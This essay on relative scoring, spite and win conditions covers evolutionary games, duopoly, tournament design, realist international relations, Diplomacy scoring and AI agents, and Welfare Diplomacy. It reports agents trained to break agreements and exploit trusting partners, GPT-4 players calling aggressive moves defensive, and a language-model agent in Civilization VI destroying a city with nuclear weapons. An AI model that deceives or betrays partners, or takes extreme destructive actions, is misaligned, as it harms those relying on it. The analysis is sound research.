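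Suppose $N$ players all meet one another and the strategy with the best average spreads. A single newcomer meets $N-1$ incumbents. Each incumbent meets the newcomer once and other incumbents $N-2$ times, so whatever it loses to the newcomer makes up one part in $N-1$ of its average. Working through the averages, the newcomer spreads exactly when its strategy pays under the relative score with

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

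In a population of two, selection depends only on the difference between the players' scores. In a population of four playing the Stag Hunt, a lone deserter averages 3 while the hunters average 2.67, so deserting spreads. With five players the two strategies tie, and with six the hunters average 3.2 and outscore the deserter. As the population grows, $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero and selection favours the players with the highest absolute scores.

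*Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) gives a short proof for two players. Let $\pi(x,y)$ be the payoff from playing $x$ against $y$. A strategy $x^*$ is stable in Schaffer's sense if $\pi(x^*,x) \geq \pi(x,x^*)$ for every alternative $x$, meaning that no alternative outscores it head to head. When both players use $x^*$, the margin between them is zero, so stability means that neither can gain a positive margin by switching. Both players using $x^*$ is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game scored at $\lambda = 1$.

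They also show how wasteful the result can be:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |
| B | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Action A earns a player more points than action B whatever the other player does, and both do best when both choose A. But when players are scored relative to their rivals, B is the only stable strategy. A player who switches from A to B against an A player loses 2 points, but the opponent loses 3, so the switcher moves ahead. If both switch, both get nothing. Biologists call this spite whatever the motive, though here the harm simply improves the switcher's relative score.

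Imitation can have the same effect as selection. Duersch and colleagues note in a revised paper, *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2011), that players who copy whoever is doing best often end up at the stable strategy too. Training methods that keep only the top scorers from a small pool of agents might therefore favour harmful play, even if each agent's reward is its own total score.

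A large population does not always provide protection. In *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, Morgan and Steiglitz (2003) modelled contests after which the loser may adopt the winner's type. They gave weight $\alpha$ to the head-to-head comparison and the rest to the comparison of population averages. They found analytically that $\alpha$ plays the same role as $\lambda$, whatever the population size.

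They applied this to the Hawk–Dove game, in which two Doves share a resource worth $V$, a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, and two Hawks fight over it at a total cost of $C$. With $V = 0.4$ and $C = 0.6$, their simulated population of 1,000 settled at 667 Hawks when $\alpha$ was 0 and 815 when it was 0.1. The Doves died out when $\alpha$ was 0.2 or higher. Players in an all-Hawk population average −0.1 per contest, compared with the 0.2 they would get in an all-Dove population.

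Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's idea to small groups of neighbouring countries that can divide a resource peacefully or fight over it. In their model, the preferences that survive selection lead countries to reject some peaceful divisions that they would accept at a Nash equilibrium. This result is theoretical, and real countries usually die out too rarely for selection to shape their preferences.

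### Two firms and their customers

*Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) showed that when firms are large enough to affect the price, those that maximise profit may not be the likeliest to survive. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but if it hurts its rivals more than itself, it is still likelier to survive than they are. This is an exception to some economists' argument that competition leaves only profit-maximisers because other firms die out.

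The Cournot duopoly makes this precise. In this market, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers take everything. If the price is $1 - Q$, where $Q = q_1 + q_2$ is total output, and production costs nothing, firm 1's profit is $q_1(1 - q_1 - q_2)$, which is highest at $q_1 = (1 - q_2)/2$. By symmetry, both firms produce 1/3, the price is 1/3 and each firm earns 1/9.

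Now suppose that each firm maximises the difference between the two profits:

$$(q_1 - q_2)(1 - q_1 - q_2) = q_1 - q_1^2 - q_2 + q_2^2$$

The terms in $q_1$ don't involve $q_2$, so firm 1 does best at $q_1 = 1/2$ whatever its rival does. When both firms produce $1/2$, total output is 1, the price falls to the cost of production, which is zero, and neither firm makes a profit. For weights $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, each firm produces $1/(3-\lambda)$.

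A firm would do this because expanding beyond 1/3 can reduce its rival's profit more than its own. If one firm expands to 1/2 while the other stays at 1/3, the price drops to 1/6. The expanding firm's profit falls from 4/36 to 3/36, while its rival's falls twice as much, from 4/36 to 2/36.

Buyers benefit when the firms switch from maximising profit to maximising the difference between their own profit and their rival's. Buyers' surplus, the amount by which what they would have been willing to pay exceeds what they do pay, is $Q^2/2$, and it rises from 2/9 to 1/2. The firms together lose 2/9, so society gains a net 1/18. Aggression between rivals is therefore not always a social harm, and judging it requires counting its effects on people outside the game. But the benefit lasts only while both firms stay in business. A sole surviving firm would produce 1/2 and charge 1/2, which is more than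 the original duopoly price.

### Tournaments that rank their entrants

Competitions between programs usually reward the highest-ranked entrants, so the prize depends on relative scores. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld uses a modified Prisoner's Dilemma tournament to explain the problem. Every program plays every other for many rounds. Occasionally, a program can remove 100 points from its opponent's score without changing its own, and the opponent can't detect this and so can't retaliate. Doing so benefits a program only if it is rewarded for its rank rather than its total, because the opponent may then drop below it in the table. A program rewarded for its rank would even give up a few of its own points to do it.

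Rewarding entrants in proportion to their totals would remove the incentive, but Oesterheld thinks it impractical. The organisers would pay people just for entering, and an entry fee to prevent that might bring the contest under gambling law. Much of the reward is also prestige, which organisers can't hand out in measured amounts.

His remedy is to split the entrants at random into two groups. Entrants in group A play only those in group B, and the organisers rank each group separately. An entrant then never meets anyone it is ranked against, so it can't improve its position by hurting an opponent.

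Splitting the entrants into two groups gives less information about each program. With 40 entrants, a full round-robin tests each program against 39 opponents, while two groups of 20 test it against only 20. (Oesterheld writes 19, apparently a slip.) Results based on fewer opponents are noisier, so a good program is more likely to miss first place through bad luck.

Spectators can also undo the remedy. If the organisers publish the programs, anyone can run the full tournament and announce an overall winner, which gives entrants who want that title a reason to hurt their opponents again. Publishing only total scores still lets people compare the winners of the two groups. Publishing only the rankings would prevent this, but it would hide near-ties and might encourage high-risk strategies, because a close second would earn no more credit than a distant one.

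The political scientist Robert Axelrod's two tournaments for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are a useful comparison, because they judged programs by total score. The famous winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It can never finish a match ahead, since it defects only after its opponent has. As an invented example, take two copies of tit for tat and two programs that always defect, and let all four play one another for ten rounds with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier:

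| | Total points | Sum of margins |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 + 9 + 9 = 48 | −8 |
| Always defect | 10 + 13 + 13 = 36 | +8 |

Tit for tat wins easily when programs are ranked by total points but comes last when they are ranked by margins, so this cooperative program owed much of its success to Axelrod's choice to add up points. His tournaments still gave participants the incentive that worries Oesterheld, which is to hurt opponents in order to rank higher, because Axelrod gave the top-ranked programs a lot of attention. Oesterheld guesses that the incentive made little difference there, since a simple Prisoner's Dilemma offers few ways to hurt an opponent without losing many points oneself. He expects more such opportunities in complex games.

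The size of the field also matters. In a tournament with only one copy of each program, always-defect would win 13–9 even on total points. With two entrants, a ranking is zero-sum, but in a large field a randomly chosen opponent is unlikely to be the one an entrant needs to overtake to move up. However, if only two entrants have a real chance of winning and their programs can recognise each other, their match is effectively zero-sum no matter how many others take part.

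### Do states score themselves this way?

Scholars of international relations have long argued over whether $\lambda$ is above zero for real rivals. Liberals hold that states pursue absolute gains, meaning whatever leaves them better off. Realists hold that, with no world government to protect them, states must watch their gains relative to others. Joseph Grieco put the realist case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988): a state will turn down even a very profitable agreement if it expects its partner to gain more. He wrote a state's utility as

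$$U = V - k(W - V)$$

where $V$ is its own payoff, $W$ is its partner's and $k$ is its sensitivity to the gap. Dividing by $1+k$ turns this into the relative score above, with $\lambda = k/(1+k)$. Two states in the Stag Hunt would stop cooperating once $k$ passed 1/3.

Lieshout (1992) points out in *Neo-institutional realism* that Grieco's formula allows more cooperation than his verbal argument does. If a state expects 25 from an agreement, its partner expects 60 and $k$ is 0.7, the state's utility is $25 - 0.7 \times 35 = 0.5$. This is positive, so the state should sign even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout also objects that both the formula and the verbal argument ignore what happens without an agreement. For example, a state facing destruction by a common enemy will accept an ally that gains more from the alliance.

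The number of rivals also matters. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agrees that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but finds that its effect is weaker with more than two states and much less important if the underlying game isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stag Hunt supports the latter finding for small weights, although a weight above 1/4 turns that game into a Prisoner's Dilemma as well.

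Grieco objected that Snidal had chosen assumptions that avoided the realist argument. Snidal replied in their joint exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), with a further proof that the effect of the number of states doesn't depend on the disputed assumptions. Snidal's position seems stronger, and it fits the $1/(N-1)$ result for selection. But it gives little reassurance when two great powers matter far more to each other than other states do, and Snidal acknowledges that relative gains may affect cooperation when a few states dominate.

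Robert Powell questioned whether $k$ belongs in a state's preferences. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), he built a model in which states care about relative gains because of the constraints they face. To take an example that is not from his paper, suppose that a state which gets ahead this year can use its lead to seize $k$ units next year for every unit of the gap. A state that wants only to maximise its own total over the two years will then value an agreement at $V - k(W - V)$, as in Grieco's formula. If conquest would lose the state more than it gained, $k$ drops to zero and the same state no longer minds if its partner gains more.

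*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay on a political scientist's website, draws on Powell to argue that participants in the debate mistake an effect for a cause. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it is a monopolist or has many competitors, and they attribute differences in its behaviour to its situation. The essay also argues that when states bargain over something like territory, all gains are relative, because one side can get more only if the other gets less. In that case, as in any constant-sum game, the value of $\lambda$ makes no difference.

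Powell's account gives the most useful test of when relative scoring describes real rivals, which is whether one side could later use its lead to take something from the other. Two nuclear powers may well meet this test, while two countries trading under a secure peace mostly don't. For states, then, $\lambda$ can fall when circumstances improve. But an owner who gives an agent a relative objective fixes $\lambda$ in advance, even against a rival that could never use its lead.

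## Win conditions: sole victory, shared draws and partial credit

Many games base the result on who wins rather than on the margin between players. Their designers must then decide what everyone else gets, which might be nothing, an equal share of a draw, or partial credit for a good position. Diplomacy is useful for studying this choice because its players have argued about it for half a century and use several systems to score the same board position.

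### How Diplomacy works

Diplomacy's map has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. Each of the seven powers starts with as many units as centres, and a power that gains centres can build more units. Every turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one or support another unit, and fleets can carry armies over water. There are no dice and all units are equally strong, so a unit can't push another out of a province without help.

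Players in Diplomacy need allies even though only one of them can win, because a power that fights alone makes little progress. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. France orders an army from Paris into Burgundy, and Germany orders one there from Munich. The armies bounce, and neither gets in. If a French army in Marseilles supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if an Italian army in Piedmont attacks Marseilles, it cuts off that support, and the armies from Paris and Munich bounce again. Germany therefore needs Italy's help to keep France out.

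In the standard game, players negotiate before each turn, but their promises aren't binding. In the "no-press" version, which most trained agents play, they can't talk at all. An outright win, which takes 18 centres, is called a solo. Without one, the game continues until all the surviving players agree to a draw or time runs out. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), which introduced an agent called DipNet, used a dataset of more than 150,000 human games. About 60% of them ended in draws, so the value of a draw matters in most games.

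### "Win only" against "strong second"

Allan Calhamer, who designed Diplomacy, took a side in this argument in a 1974 article, which Heathley Baines quotes and summarises in the blog post *How to Play Diplomacy (part 3)*. Calhamer described two schools. The "Win Only" school held that a player who can't win should try to draw. The "Strong Second" school also wanted to credit other results, such as finishing second with ten or more units while somebody else won.

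Calhamer agreed with the first school. He pointed out that the rulebook recognises only victory and a draw as objectives. A power with 18 centres holds more than all the others combined, so in his view a loser with 16 centres has lost just as much as a loser with one.

He also had a more practical argument. When the leader gets close to 18 centres and losers get nothing, the second-placed player has to stop fighting its neighbours and join them against the leader. Calhamer thought this was one of the most dramatic parts of the game. But if second place earns credit, the same player may do better by helping the leader win in return for keeping its own centres. Partial credit for losers can therefore turn attacks away from the strongest power and towards the weaker ones.

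The size of the credit matters, though. NADF's *World DipCon 2025 Tournament Rules and Scoring* (2024) sets out the mixed system used at the 2025 world championship. A solo earns 400 points, and the other survivors get 4 points per centre. If nobody wins outright, each survivor gets 10 points per centre and an equal share of 60 points, and a sole leader gets a bonus of 2 points per centre. Suppose three powers hold 17, 10 and 7 centres. The second power would get 120 points if the game ended there, but only 40 if the leader took its last centre from the third power and won. The second power therefore has a strong reason to stop the leader, despite the consolation points.

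### Two ways to split a draw

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, describe the two most common ways to score a draw. Under draw-size scoring, all survivors get an equal share, so each of $n$ survivors gets $1/n$. Calhamer himself designed the simplest version, according to *Tournament Scoring*, a series on another Diplomacy blog. Under sum-of-squares scoring, a player with $C_i$ centres gets

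$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

A solo earns everything under both rules. The shares always add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum either way. (*Welfare Diplomacy*, a variant designed to reward peace, changes this.)

Suppose three powers hold 12, 11 and 11 centres, and the leader takes one from a rival. The leader's sum-of-squares share rises from 144/386, or 37.3%, to 169/390, or 43.3%. The victim's share falls from 31.3% to 25.6%, while the third power loses only 0.3 percentage points. Under draw-size scoring, each power's share is one third both before and after the attack.

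Adding a weak fourth power shows that the rules also differ in which opponent they reward a player for attacking. The table starts with the four powers holding 12, 11, 10 and 1 centres. It includes the championship system and a simpler rule that divides the points for a draw in proportion to centres.

| Leader's choice | New split | Draw-size | Proportional | Sum-of-squares | 2025 championship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
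| Take nothing | 12, 11, 10, 1 | 25.0% | 35.3% | 39.3% | 159 points |
| Take a centre from the second power | 13, 10, 10, 1 | 25.0% | 38.2% | 45.7% | 171 points |
| Take the weakest power's only centre | 13, 11, 10, 0 | 33.3% | 38.2% | 43.3% | 176 points |

Draw-size scoring rewards only the elimination, while proportional scoring rewards both attacks equally. Sum-of-squares scoring favours attacking the strongest rival. When a power with $C_i$ centres takes one from a power with $C_j$ centres, the sum of squares changes by $2(C_i - C_j + 1)$. The attacker's own square is divided by this sum, so the attacker scores more when the victim is larger. The championship system favours eliminating the weakest power, because one fewer survivor then shares the 60 points.

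The rules also affect what the other players want. Under draw-size scoring, eliminating the weakest power raises every survivor's share to a third, whoever attacks, so each of them wants it eliminated but would prefer that another player do it. Under sum-of-squares scoring, the second power's share falls from 33.1% to 31.0% if the leader takes the weakest power's last centre, so the second power has a reason to defend the weakest power or take the centre first.

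Some tournaments add points for rank. *Tournament Scoring* describes one system, C-Diplo, that gives 38 points to the player with the most centres, 14 to the second and 1 for each centre held. In the same position, the second power could take a single centre from the leader, swap places with it and gain 25 points, which makes the leader by far its best target.

These figures cover only what a successful attack would earn in a draw. They leave out that a strong rival is harder to attack and that extra centres bring a player closer to a solo victory. Baines thinks draw-based scoring makes people play negatively and aim only to survive, while scoring by centres encourages them to grab centres opportunistically, especially near the end. This is one player's judgement, but it mostly fits the arithmetic, except that a player who only wants a larger share of a draw still has a reason to eliminate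 somebody.

### When a gamble pays

Scoring rules also affect how much risk a player should take. Suppose a power can leave its own centres undefended and throw every unit into a bid for 18, and that it will end up with nothing if the bid fails. It should try only if its chance of success is higher than the value of a draw as a share of the value of a solo. With a split of 12, 11, 8 and 3, the minimum chances are:

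| | Draws pay nothing | Draw-size | Sum-of-squares | 2025 championship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power with 12 centres | Any chance | 25% | 43% | 40% |
| Power with 3 centres | Any chance | 25% | 3% | 11% |

If only a sole winner scores, a safe draw is worth no more than a defeat, so even a reckless attack is worth trying. Awarding points for draws makes players more careful, but sum-of-squares scoring has this effect mainly on strong players. A power with three centres has almost nothing to lose under sum-of-squares scoring, whereas under draw-size scoring it would get as much from a draw as the leader.

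Sum-of-squares scoring can even reward a gamble that has no chance of producing a solo. In the 12, 11 and 11 position, suppose the two smaller powers fight a battle that each is equally likely to win, and the winner takes three centres from the loser. The winner's share would be 48.5% and the loser's 15.8%, for an average of 32.2%, slightly more than the 31.3% each would get by not fighting. The extra comes from the leader's share. The gamble pays off on average because gaining three centres raises the square of a power's centre count by more than losing three lowers it.

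A scoring rule can also discourage conflict. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) discusses ending the game after a fixed number of turns and scoring each player by the square root of its number of centres. The same battle would then lower both players' expected scores. The paper suggests that this might greatly reduce conflict, because the risk of losing centres would often outweigh the expected gain from taking them.

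### What trained agents play for

Most of the best-known Diplomacy agents have used sum-of-squares scoring. Gray and colleagues built SearchBot, which imitates human play and then searches for better moves, and trained the part that judges positions to predict sum-of-squares scores. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used the same rule to score draws for DORA, an agent trained without human games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) also used it to score draws for Diplodocus, an agent trained to stay closer to human play. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model for the game and evaluates it with sum-of-squares scoring, including in games against six copies of Meta's agent Cicero, and also counts wins, survivals and defeats.

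Other agents learned from different rewards. DipNet's designers first trained it to imitate people, then trained a version of it by self-play. Half of that version's reward came from changes in its centres during the game, with 1 point added for each centre gained and 1 subtracted for each centre lost. The other half came from the result. A solo earned 34 points, and a draw split 34 points in proportion to centres. Anthony and colleagues gave their agents 1 for a solo and, in a draw, the agent's share of all the centres held. They ended games in draws at random times, partly to give agents a reason to survive when they were unlikely to win.

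Researchers have sometimes evaluated agents under a different scoring rule from the one used in training. Anthony and colleagues trained agents on shares of centres, but in their evaluations the survivors of an unfinished game split the score equally. An agent might therefore have learned to collect centres that did not raise its evaluation score unless they led to a win. SearchBot faced a similar mismatch when it played people, because the human host of each game chose the scoring. It still averaged 26.6% over 116 games, compared with 14.3% for an average player. It won 16 games, drew 43 and lost 57.

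High scores don't show how aggressive an agent is, but two of these studies also measured how agents treated each other. Anthony and colleagues counted intrusions, meaning moves into a province that another power's unit occupies or into another power's supply centre, and support for such moves. They then calculated how often two powers close enough to intrude on each other both refrained. Training by their method, best response policy iteration, made the agents less peaceful. The agents still cooperated, but they supported other powers' defences less and other powers' moves more.

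*No Press Diplomacy* counted how often a power used a support order to help another power, and how often that help made the difference between success and failure:

| | Support orders that helped another power | Share of that help that was decisive |
|---|---|---|
| People, with negotiation | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| People, no press | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| DipNet, after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

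Self-play made DipNet offer help more often but less effectively. Multiplying the two columns gives about 8 decisive acts of help per 1,000 support orders before self-play and 5 afterwards. Human players who could talk to each other gave about 34.

Neither study shows that the scoring rule caused these changes. Agents trained on draw-size scoring might have become less peaceful too, because any agent that learns to exploit openings may attack more than one that imitates people. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train the same agent under two rules and compare how much it attacks. No one seems to have published such an experiment in Diplomacy.

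The closest thing to a test of the reward for gaining centres is a comparison that Anthony and colleagues didn't design for that purpose. They trained an agent with A2C, the same general learning method as DipNet's self-play version, but left out the reward for gaining centres during the game. One copy of their agent averaged 3.5% against six copies of DipNet's version, while one copy of DipNet's version averaged 17.0% against six of theirs. The reward for centres may have helped, but the two agents also had different neural networks and training set-ups. The scores also don't show which agent attacked more.

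### Alliances in a zero-sum game

An alliance dilemma arises in a zero-sum game with three or more players when allies can gain at the others' expense but each may be tempted to turn on its partner.

As an invented example, suppose powers A and B hold 11 centres each and C holds 12. A and B have agreed to attack C together. If both keep the agreement, each takes two centres from C. If only one keeps it, the other takes three centres from its undefended ally, and the attack on C fails. If both break it, they fight to a standstill and C takes a centre from each. The sum-of-squares shares for A and B are:

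| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 42.0%, 42.0% | 15.8%, 48.5% |
| A breaks it | 48.5%, 15.8% | 25.3%, 25.3% |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the three players' shares always add up to 100%. C gets 49.5% if A and B turn on each other and only 15.9% if they cooperate.

The allies cooperate here to take centres from C, so their cooperation is itself aggression. If they become more trustworthy, they may attack each other less and C more.

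The dilemma also depends on the scoring. All three powers survive in every cell of the table, so under draw-size scoring each would get a third whatever A and B did. A and B would then have no reason to betray each other, but they would also have little reason to attack C unless one of them hoped for a solo win.

### Broken agreements and sanctions

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied these temptations in the full seven-player game. They took agents trained by the method of Anthony and colleagues, kept their learned policies fixed and let them make agreements about the coming turn. In one version, two agents could agree to peace, which meant not entering each other's supply centres or occupied provinces and not helping anyone else do so. In the other, they could agree on the exact moves both would make.

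The agents simulated the next turn to estimate how a possible agreement would change their chances of winning. To choose between detailed agreements, they used the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains:

$$(d_1 - d_1^0)(d_2 - d_2^0)$$

Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two sides' chances of winning under the deal, and $d_1^0$ and $d_2^0$ are their chances without it. For example, if a deal raises both sides' chances by 4 percentage points, the product of the gains is 16, while gains of 6 and 2 have a product of 12. The agents would choose the first deal, although each deal adds 8 points in total. Choosing the deal with the higher product makes an offer more likely to be acceptable to both sides.

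When agreements were binding, negotiators won more often than agents that couldn't communicate, by up to 56% with peace agreements and up to 149% with agreements on exact moves. This may be partly because a peace agreement only rules out attacks between the two partners, while partners who agree on moves can also coordinate an attack on another player.

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their agreements. A simple deviator chose its moves as if it had agreed to nothing. A conditional deviator assumed that its partner would keep the agreement and looked for the best way to exploit that. Conditional deviators won two to three times as often as the agents that always kept their agreements.

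The researchers tried two defences. Some agents stopped making agreements with any player that had broken one. Others, called sanctioning agents, kept their own agreements but changed their goal after a breach. If agent $j$ had broken an agreement with agent $i$, then $i$ chose its moves to maximise

$$V_i - \alpha V_j$$

where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are the two agents' estimated chances of winning and $\alpha$ was set to 1. This is relative scoring with a weight of 1, but aimed at a single opponent and only after a breach. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, compare such an agent to an opponent with a grudge. The comparison is apt. After a breach, the agent will give up some of its own chance of winning to reduce the offender's, so its objective amounts to spite that only betrayal switches on.

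Both defences reduced the advantage of breaking agreements, and sanctions worked better. When most players were sanctioning agents, those agents won more often than conditional deviators did.

Kramár and colleagues also tuned a deviator to wait until it had a lot to gain and the other players had little power to retaliate, and it did slightly better than a less patient one. Against six sanctioning agents, it kept at least 99.7% of its agreements and won only 1.0% to 1.7% more often than they did. With peace agreements, it first broke one around turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won more than half of the few games in which it cheated.

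Sanctions are therefore only a partial solution. Punishing a cheat sets back the agent that does it, so an agent that kept learning might stop and leave the punishment to others. Kramár and colleagues describe a population of sanctioning agents as close to an equilibrium but not at one. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a way to track reputations, might make honesty more stable.

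In the experiments, the win condition alone did not determine whether an agent benefited from breaking a promise. Diplomacy's rules and the agents' estimates of their chances of winning stayed the same throughout, but the benefit depended on how the other players responded. The main results cover wins and broken agreements, not attacks, so it is unclear whether sanctions made the games more peaceful overall. Sanctions deter some betrayals, but carrying them out can also lead to more attacks on the offender.

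### Several ways to win

In Diplomacy, a player can win outright only by taking territory. The strategy game Civilization VI offers six ways to win: science, culture, domination, religion, diplomacy and score. A player can therefore win without taking a city from anyone, which should make attacks less necessary. But a peaceful victory still defeats everyone else, so a player who is about to lose to a rival's science or culture has as much reason to stop that rival as a Diplomacy player has to stop a power with 17 centres.

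A blog post by a developer who builds AI for governments, *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), describes a game in which this seems to have happened. The developer connected a language-model agent to Civilization VI. By the middle of the game, the agent had a dominant trade network, alliances along its borders and a diplomatic victory within reach. But French culture had been spreading through the map's cities for about a hundred turns, and by the time the agent recognised the threat, its peaceful countermeasures no longer worked. On turn 305, it used two nuclear devices to destroy the French city of Toulouse. France still won, but not through the cultural victory the agent had been trying to prevent.

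One explanation is that when a rival is about to win and second place is worth nothing, an extreme attack can be a justified gamble even if it has only a small chance of stopping the rival. The same agent had little reason to attack France while its own diplomatic victory looked likely. Several routes to victory may therefore keep a game peaceful for a long time, then make it suddenly violent when one player is close to winning and the others have no peaceful way left to stop it.

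Another possible explanation is that the agent could see only what it requested through its tools. The developer reports that agents often missed threats they hadn't thought to check for. In another game, France spread its religion for 76 turns without a response from the agent, although the agent had tools to track religion and instructions to use them. An agent that had noticed French culture earlier might have countered it peacefully under the same win conditions.

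The Toulouse attack is a single anecdote, and the developer didn't replay the game with the cultural victory switched off to see whether the agent would still have attacked. Civilization VI lets players disable individual victory types, so this test would be fairly easy to set up.

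## Scoring welfare instead of conquest: Welfare Diplomacy

The closest thing to a test of one Diplomacy player under two scoring rules uses language models that were not trained under either rule. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues kept the map and the movement rules, changed what players score, and had models play both versions. *Welfare Diplomacy* reports that the models took far fewer centres from each other in the new game. The prompts also differed, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the scoring.

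### Points for centres without armies

Welfare Diplomacy makes three changes to the standard game:

- After each winter, a player gets welfare points equal to its supply centres minus its units.
- The game ends after a fixed number of years, not when somebody reaches 18 centres.
- Each player tries to maximise its own points, and there is no winner.

Players can disband as many units as they like each winter, and they never lose points they have already earned.

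A power with five centres earns nothing that year if it has five units, and 5 points if it has none. All seven powers can therefore gain by disarming together, which is impossible in the zero-sum standard game. Together they can earn at most 34 points a year, and Mukobi and colleagues wrote a fixed policy that achieves this. Under this policy, the powers divide the neutral centres peacefully, so that Italy has four centres and everyone else five, and disband all their units at the end of the first year.

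Conquest can still raise a player's score. Suppose everyone has disarmed and one power rebuilds a single unit, which loses it one point that winter. If the unit takes an undefended centre the next year and then disbands, its owner earns an extra point every winter until the game ends. Unless somebody retaliates, the power recovers the lost point after one year and is ahead after two. Universal disarmament earns the players the most points, but it also minimizes the points a player must give up to attack.

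### Disarming under threat of retaliation

Mukobi and colleagues prove that disarmament can be stable on a simplified board with at least six players. Each player starts with one unit in its home centre, which borders one neutral centre. The neutral centres all border each other. The game lasts $T$ years, and the players follow a plan:

1. On the first turn, each player takes the neutral centre next to its home, which gives it two centres and one unit.
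2. Nobody moves again until year $k$.
3. In the winter of year $k$, everyone disbands.
4. If a player departs from the plan, the others together take enough of its centres that it gains nothing by doing so.

A player earns 1 point a year before year $k$ and 2 points a year from then on, for a total of

$$(k-1) + 2(T-k+1) = 2T - k + 1$$

In a ten-year game, each player earns 20 points if they all disarm in the first year, and one point less for each year they delay, down to 11 if they wait until the last. According to the theorem, the plan is a Nash equilibrium for every $k$ except $T-2$.

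A player might cheat by disarming before the others. That earns it an extra point at first, but the others still have their units. The next year, two of them can take its two centres, and a unit left in its home centre stops it from rebuilding.

Staying armed after everyone else has disbanded is more tempting. In one of the cases in the proof, a player keeps its unit in year $k$ and builds a second one:

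| | Year k | Year k+1 | Year k+2 | Year k+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for following the plan | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Points for cheating | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Cheat's total gain so far | −2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The cheat earns nothing in year $k$ because it has as many units as centres. It then takes two undefended centres and disbands one unit, which leaves it with four centres and one unit. The others can't rebuild until that winter. A year later, the cheat still has four centres and disbands its last unit. The others then take all its centres.

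If year $k+2$ is the last, a player that cheats keeps its one-point gain, so the plan fails when $k = T-2$. If the game ends a year earlier, the cheat can at best win back the points it gave up for its units. If the game ends later, the other players have time to retaliate.

The proof relies on a threat that players might not want to carry out. A player that rebuilds to punish a cheater gives up points, so it might do better to leave the punishment to others. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria are not necessarily subgame perfect, a stricter standard that requires each threat to be worth carrying out when the time comes. In standard Diplomacy, sanctions against players that broke agreements had a similar weakness.

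The theorem shows that early disarmament can be stable, but not that players will choose it. Unless the game lasts exactly three years, disarming at once and staying armed until the last winter are both equilibria under the same score, so players have to coordinate on the better one.

Players may also disagree about who gets what. In a second version of the board, two players share a single neutral centre. Each player gets the centre in a different equilibrium, and whoever gets it earns twice as many points. If both keep trying to enter, their units can bounce for the whole game and neither gets it. Mukobi and colleagues expect similar disputes on the full map, for example over the neutral centres in the Balkans. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the full game has peaceful equilibria like those on the simplified board.

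### How the language models played

Mukobi and colleagues tested six language models available in 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. In the main experiments, one model played all seven powers. Games lasted ten years by default, with three rounds of messages per turn. The researchers ran five games per condition.

"Welfare Diplomacy: Benchmarking Language Model Cooperation" compares standard Diplomacy with Welfare Diplomacy in games of several lengths by counting stolen centres, meaning centres that one player took from another. This is a reasonable measure of aggression because it leaves out neutral centres. Players stole centres at a much higher rate in the standard game.

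GPT-4's reasoning and messages also differed between the two games. In the five welfare games the researchers examined closely, its players took neutral centres, soon began disbanding units and never rearmed. They very rarely tried to enter occupied territory and didn't propose alliances against anyone. In the standard game, GPT-4's players often tried to enter occupied provinces and planned attacks on third parties, but they always described their aggressive moves as defensive. When Russia asked Austria to demilitarise Galicia, for example, Austria replied that it would do so by moving its army from there into Ukraine, which is Russian territory. Even so, these games had much less conflict than is typical when people play.

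The researchers also measured Nash welfare, the product of all seven players' average points per year. They report its seventh root to put it on the same scale as one player's points. If any player earns nothing, the score is zero, however well the others do. The fixed policy that divides the centres and disarms at once scores about 4.84, the highest possible.

GPT-4 scored highest among the models, and Claude 2.0 also beat a policy that picked its moves at random. Many of the others did no better than that policy, and Claude Instant 1.2 came last. A low score doesn't necessarily indicate aggression. Llama 2, for example, captured no extra centres and seemed to alternate between disbanding many units and rebuilding them, which suggests confusion more than hostility.

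### Exploiting the peaceful players

High welfare in these games shows that a model can cooperate with copies of itself. Mukobi and colleagues measured exploitability to find out whether this cooperation would survive a less friendly player. For a single player, exploitability is the most it can gain by changing its policy while everyone else keeps theirs. At a Nash equilibrium, this gain is zero for every player. For two players who deviate together, the researchers used the smaller of the two gains, since a joint deviation is attractive only if both benefit.

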